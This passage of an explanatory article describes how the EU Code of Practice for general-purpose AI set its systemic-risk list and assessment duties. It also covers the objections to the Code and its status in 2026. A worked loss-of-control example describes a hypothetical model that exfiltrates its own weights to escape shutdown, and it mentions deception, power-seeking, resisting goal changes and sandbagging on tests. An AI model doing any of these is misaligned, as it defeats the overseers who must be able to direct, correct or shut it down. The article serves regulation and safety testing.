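The announcements describe the chairs and vice-chairs as a group, so they do not show which meetings Zacherl led or which passages he wrote. The drafters signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the process until 10 July 2030 without permission from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The rules described below are therefore evidence of what the group agreed on and cannot be treated as his personal views.

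### How six systemic risks became four

Working Group 2 had to decide which risks every company with a sufficiently advanced model must assess. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six. The second draft listed five, and the final chapter lists four.

| First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
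| Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Same | Same |
| Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control |
| Automated AI research and development | Part of loss of human oversight | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Not on the list |

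Automated AI research means using models to speed up the development of further models. The drafters stopped treating it as a separate risk in the second draft, where they also made clear that a capability is not a risk in itself. A model that is good at AI research may be very useful, but the danger is that development becomes too fast or unpredictable for people to oversee.

The entry on manipulation became narrower. In the first draft it covered misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The final version covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

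The largest change is that the final list omits discrimination, which the second draft had included only where it was illegal and unintended. Companies must treat the four listed risks as systemic. They must still consider discrimination when they look for other risks, but they may conclude that it is not a systemic risk of their model. A possible reason for the change is that the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too.

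In the second draft, the drafters published the considerations behind their selection. These included whether the harm could spread faster than people could respond, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. The drafters also looked at practical matters, such as whether major international frameworks already recognised the risk and whether a model's provider could assess it.

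### How the assessment duties changed

In the first draft, the drafters told companies to run "best-in-class" evaluations with "high scientific rigour" but did not define either term. They printed open questions beside the rules, including how to put scientific rigour into practice and when a company could reasonably depart from it.

The second draft added definitions and numerical targets. For the highest level of risk, 80% of a company's evaluations were to be state of the art, and half were to have been reproduced. Larger companies were to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. For the most serious risks, companies were to spend at least 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on their largest project outside safety. Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools or further training.

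The drafters called these targets preliminary and asked for comments. Some would have been easy to game. A company could raise its share of reproduced evaluations by leaving out those that were hard to reproduce, even if they were the most informative, and it could meet a target measured in hours by working slowly.

The drafters dropped the targets in the third draft. They said in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the draft still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. It had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), down from 19 in the second draft. The final version of the safety and security chapter has ten, partly because the drafters merged several.

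The final chapter replaces most of the targets with descriptions of good work. A company must elicit its model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could. Its testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. Its evaluations must be internally valid, reasonably indicate how the model behaves outside the test, and produce consistent results when others repeat them.

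Some duties became weaker. The second draft committed companies to sharing their best methods and trying to make their testing tools available to others, whereas the final chapter only recognises the advantages of doing so. The first draft suggested testing a model each time the effective computation used to train it had grown fourfold. Under the final rules, companies choose when to run lighter tests during development and must justify their choice. These rules are harder to satisfy by manipulating a number, but they leave the AI Office with more to judge, because whether an evaluation is "appropriate" is more open to dispute than whether a company has met an 80% target.

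### The final procedure, applied to loss of control

All three drafts and the final chapter's title page list Zacherl as a vice-chair of Working Group 2. The drafts have a separate part on risk assessment, which matches his group's subject. In the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues combined the work of three groups without marking who wrote what.

A company must complete the procedure before it puts a model on the EU market. It first identifies the risks. To do this, it compares its model with five broad types of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and works out which could be systemic. It must then add the four risks on the fixed list. These include loss of control, which the company must assess whatever it thinks of the danger.

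The full text on Zacherl's website defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include a model deceiving people, copying itself, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals.

Next, the company builds scenarios in which the risk could become real. The Code does not prescribe any, but in one possible scenario, a company uses its new model as a programming agent on its own computers. The model copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to an outside server and runs there, where the company cannot switch it off.

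The company then collects evidence that does not depend on the particular model, for instance from research papers, incident databases and expert interviews, and uses it to design evaluations. For this scenario, it needs to know at least whether the model can escape and whether it tends to try, since a model may be able to escape but never attempt it. To test whether it can, the testers could put it in an isolated copy of the company's network and tell it to get the weights out. To test whether it tends to try, they could give it ordinary programming work in the same network and never mention escape. The first test measures a capability and the second a propensity, and the Code covers both.

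Both tests are autonomous systems evaluations like those Zacherl's former team at the UK institute worked on. Poor tools would again make the model look weaker than it is. The Code requires companies to test the model with tools that match those people are expected to use with it. Companies must also reduce the chance that the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters especially for loss of control, because a model that hides its abilities from testers is already showing some of the behaviour they are looking for.

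The testers need suitable expertise and enough time, and the Code gives 20 working days as adequate for most cases. They should also have appropriate access to the model, which can include its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well. A company may go without them if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

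The company then models how the scenario could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code does not prescribe a formula, but one simple way to estimate the likelihood is to multiply the probabilities of each stage:

P(loss of control) = P(model tries) × P(it escapes, if it tries) × P(nobody stops it, if it escapes).

With invented values of 10%, 20% and 50%, the result is 1%. The first value is the weakest part of the estimate because it depends on how the model behaves when it does not think anyone is testing it. Testers can measure the second fairly directly. If the true first value were 50%, the result would be 5%. The Code therefore also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

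Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. In the example, a tier might begin where a model can complete the escape when told to. The company has to leave a safety margin because its tests may have missed something, the model may improve later, and the safeguards may fail.

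If the risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. For example, it might confine the model more tightly and set alerts for any copying of the weights, then test whether the model can get around these measures.

The company explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, with all the relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. If a released model copies its own weights out, the company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report.

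The main weakness of the procedure is that the company writes the scenarios, sets the tiers and makes the decision. Outside evaluators and the AI Office can challenge its reasoning, but the Code sets no common threshold above which every company must stop. The second draft asked for tiers on a scale comparable between companies where possible, but the final chapter does not.

### Objections to the Code

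Three members of the European Parliament questioned the choice of chairs. According to the biographies in the Commission's announcement, ten of the thirteen experts came from EU countries, but eight worked mainly at institutions in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. In Working Group 2, all three experts came from the EU, and only Ziosi worked at an institution outside it. The Commission's answer rests on its selection criteria, which include expertise and independence as well as geography, but these do not explain why the chosen candidates were better than the other applicants.

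A related complaint, which concerned all four groups, was that companies had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had only large meetings and written comments. The AI Act gives providers a special role because they have to follow the rules. In the last round, the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

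Cornelia Kutterer and Theodoros Karathanasis argued in March 2025 that the draft contained hidden policy choices. This objection applies to Working Group 2. The group included manipulation in its list of systemic risks but not discrimination, and it let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Both decisions are partly judgements about which harms matter most. The drafters could reply that the AI Act expects the Code to help establish such a list, and that they published their criteria and explained their changes. Publishing the criteria made the choices easier to see, but the drafters were unelected. Their authority over the list was also unsettled even during the work, because the AI Office noted in the second draft that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead.

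Industry's main complaint was that the Code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Part of this complaint concerns Working Group 2, because thorough elicitation, outside testing and repeated assessment take time and money. As concessions, the drafters removed the numerical targets, reduced the work required for models similar to ones already assessed as safe, and allowed smaller companies to ask the AI Office for help. They had also written the chapter for only a handful of companies.

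Working Group 3's part of the first draft required companies to give the AI Office the same report they used internally. Some respondents called this onerous and said it would harm internal decisions. The drafters saw how that could happen, since lawyers might start to demand approval before staff could even study a systemic risk. They removed the rule and asked companies to explain their decisions instead. This was one of the clearest concessions, and the drafters had good reason to make it, because the complaint was about safety as well as the burden on companies.

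### The Code in late 2026

On 1 August 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that the Code was adequate. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that took part in the process, describes these assessments as approval by the Board and the Commission. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

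Twenty-six companies signed in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it follows the rules on transparency and copyright. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant to only a few providers.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Code remains voluntary, but companies that have not signed must show that they comply with the law in other ways and can expect more questions. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take the Code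 into account when setting a fine. It can still investigate signatories, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law.
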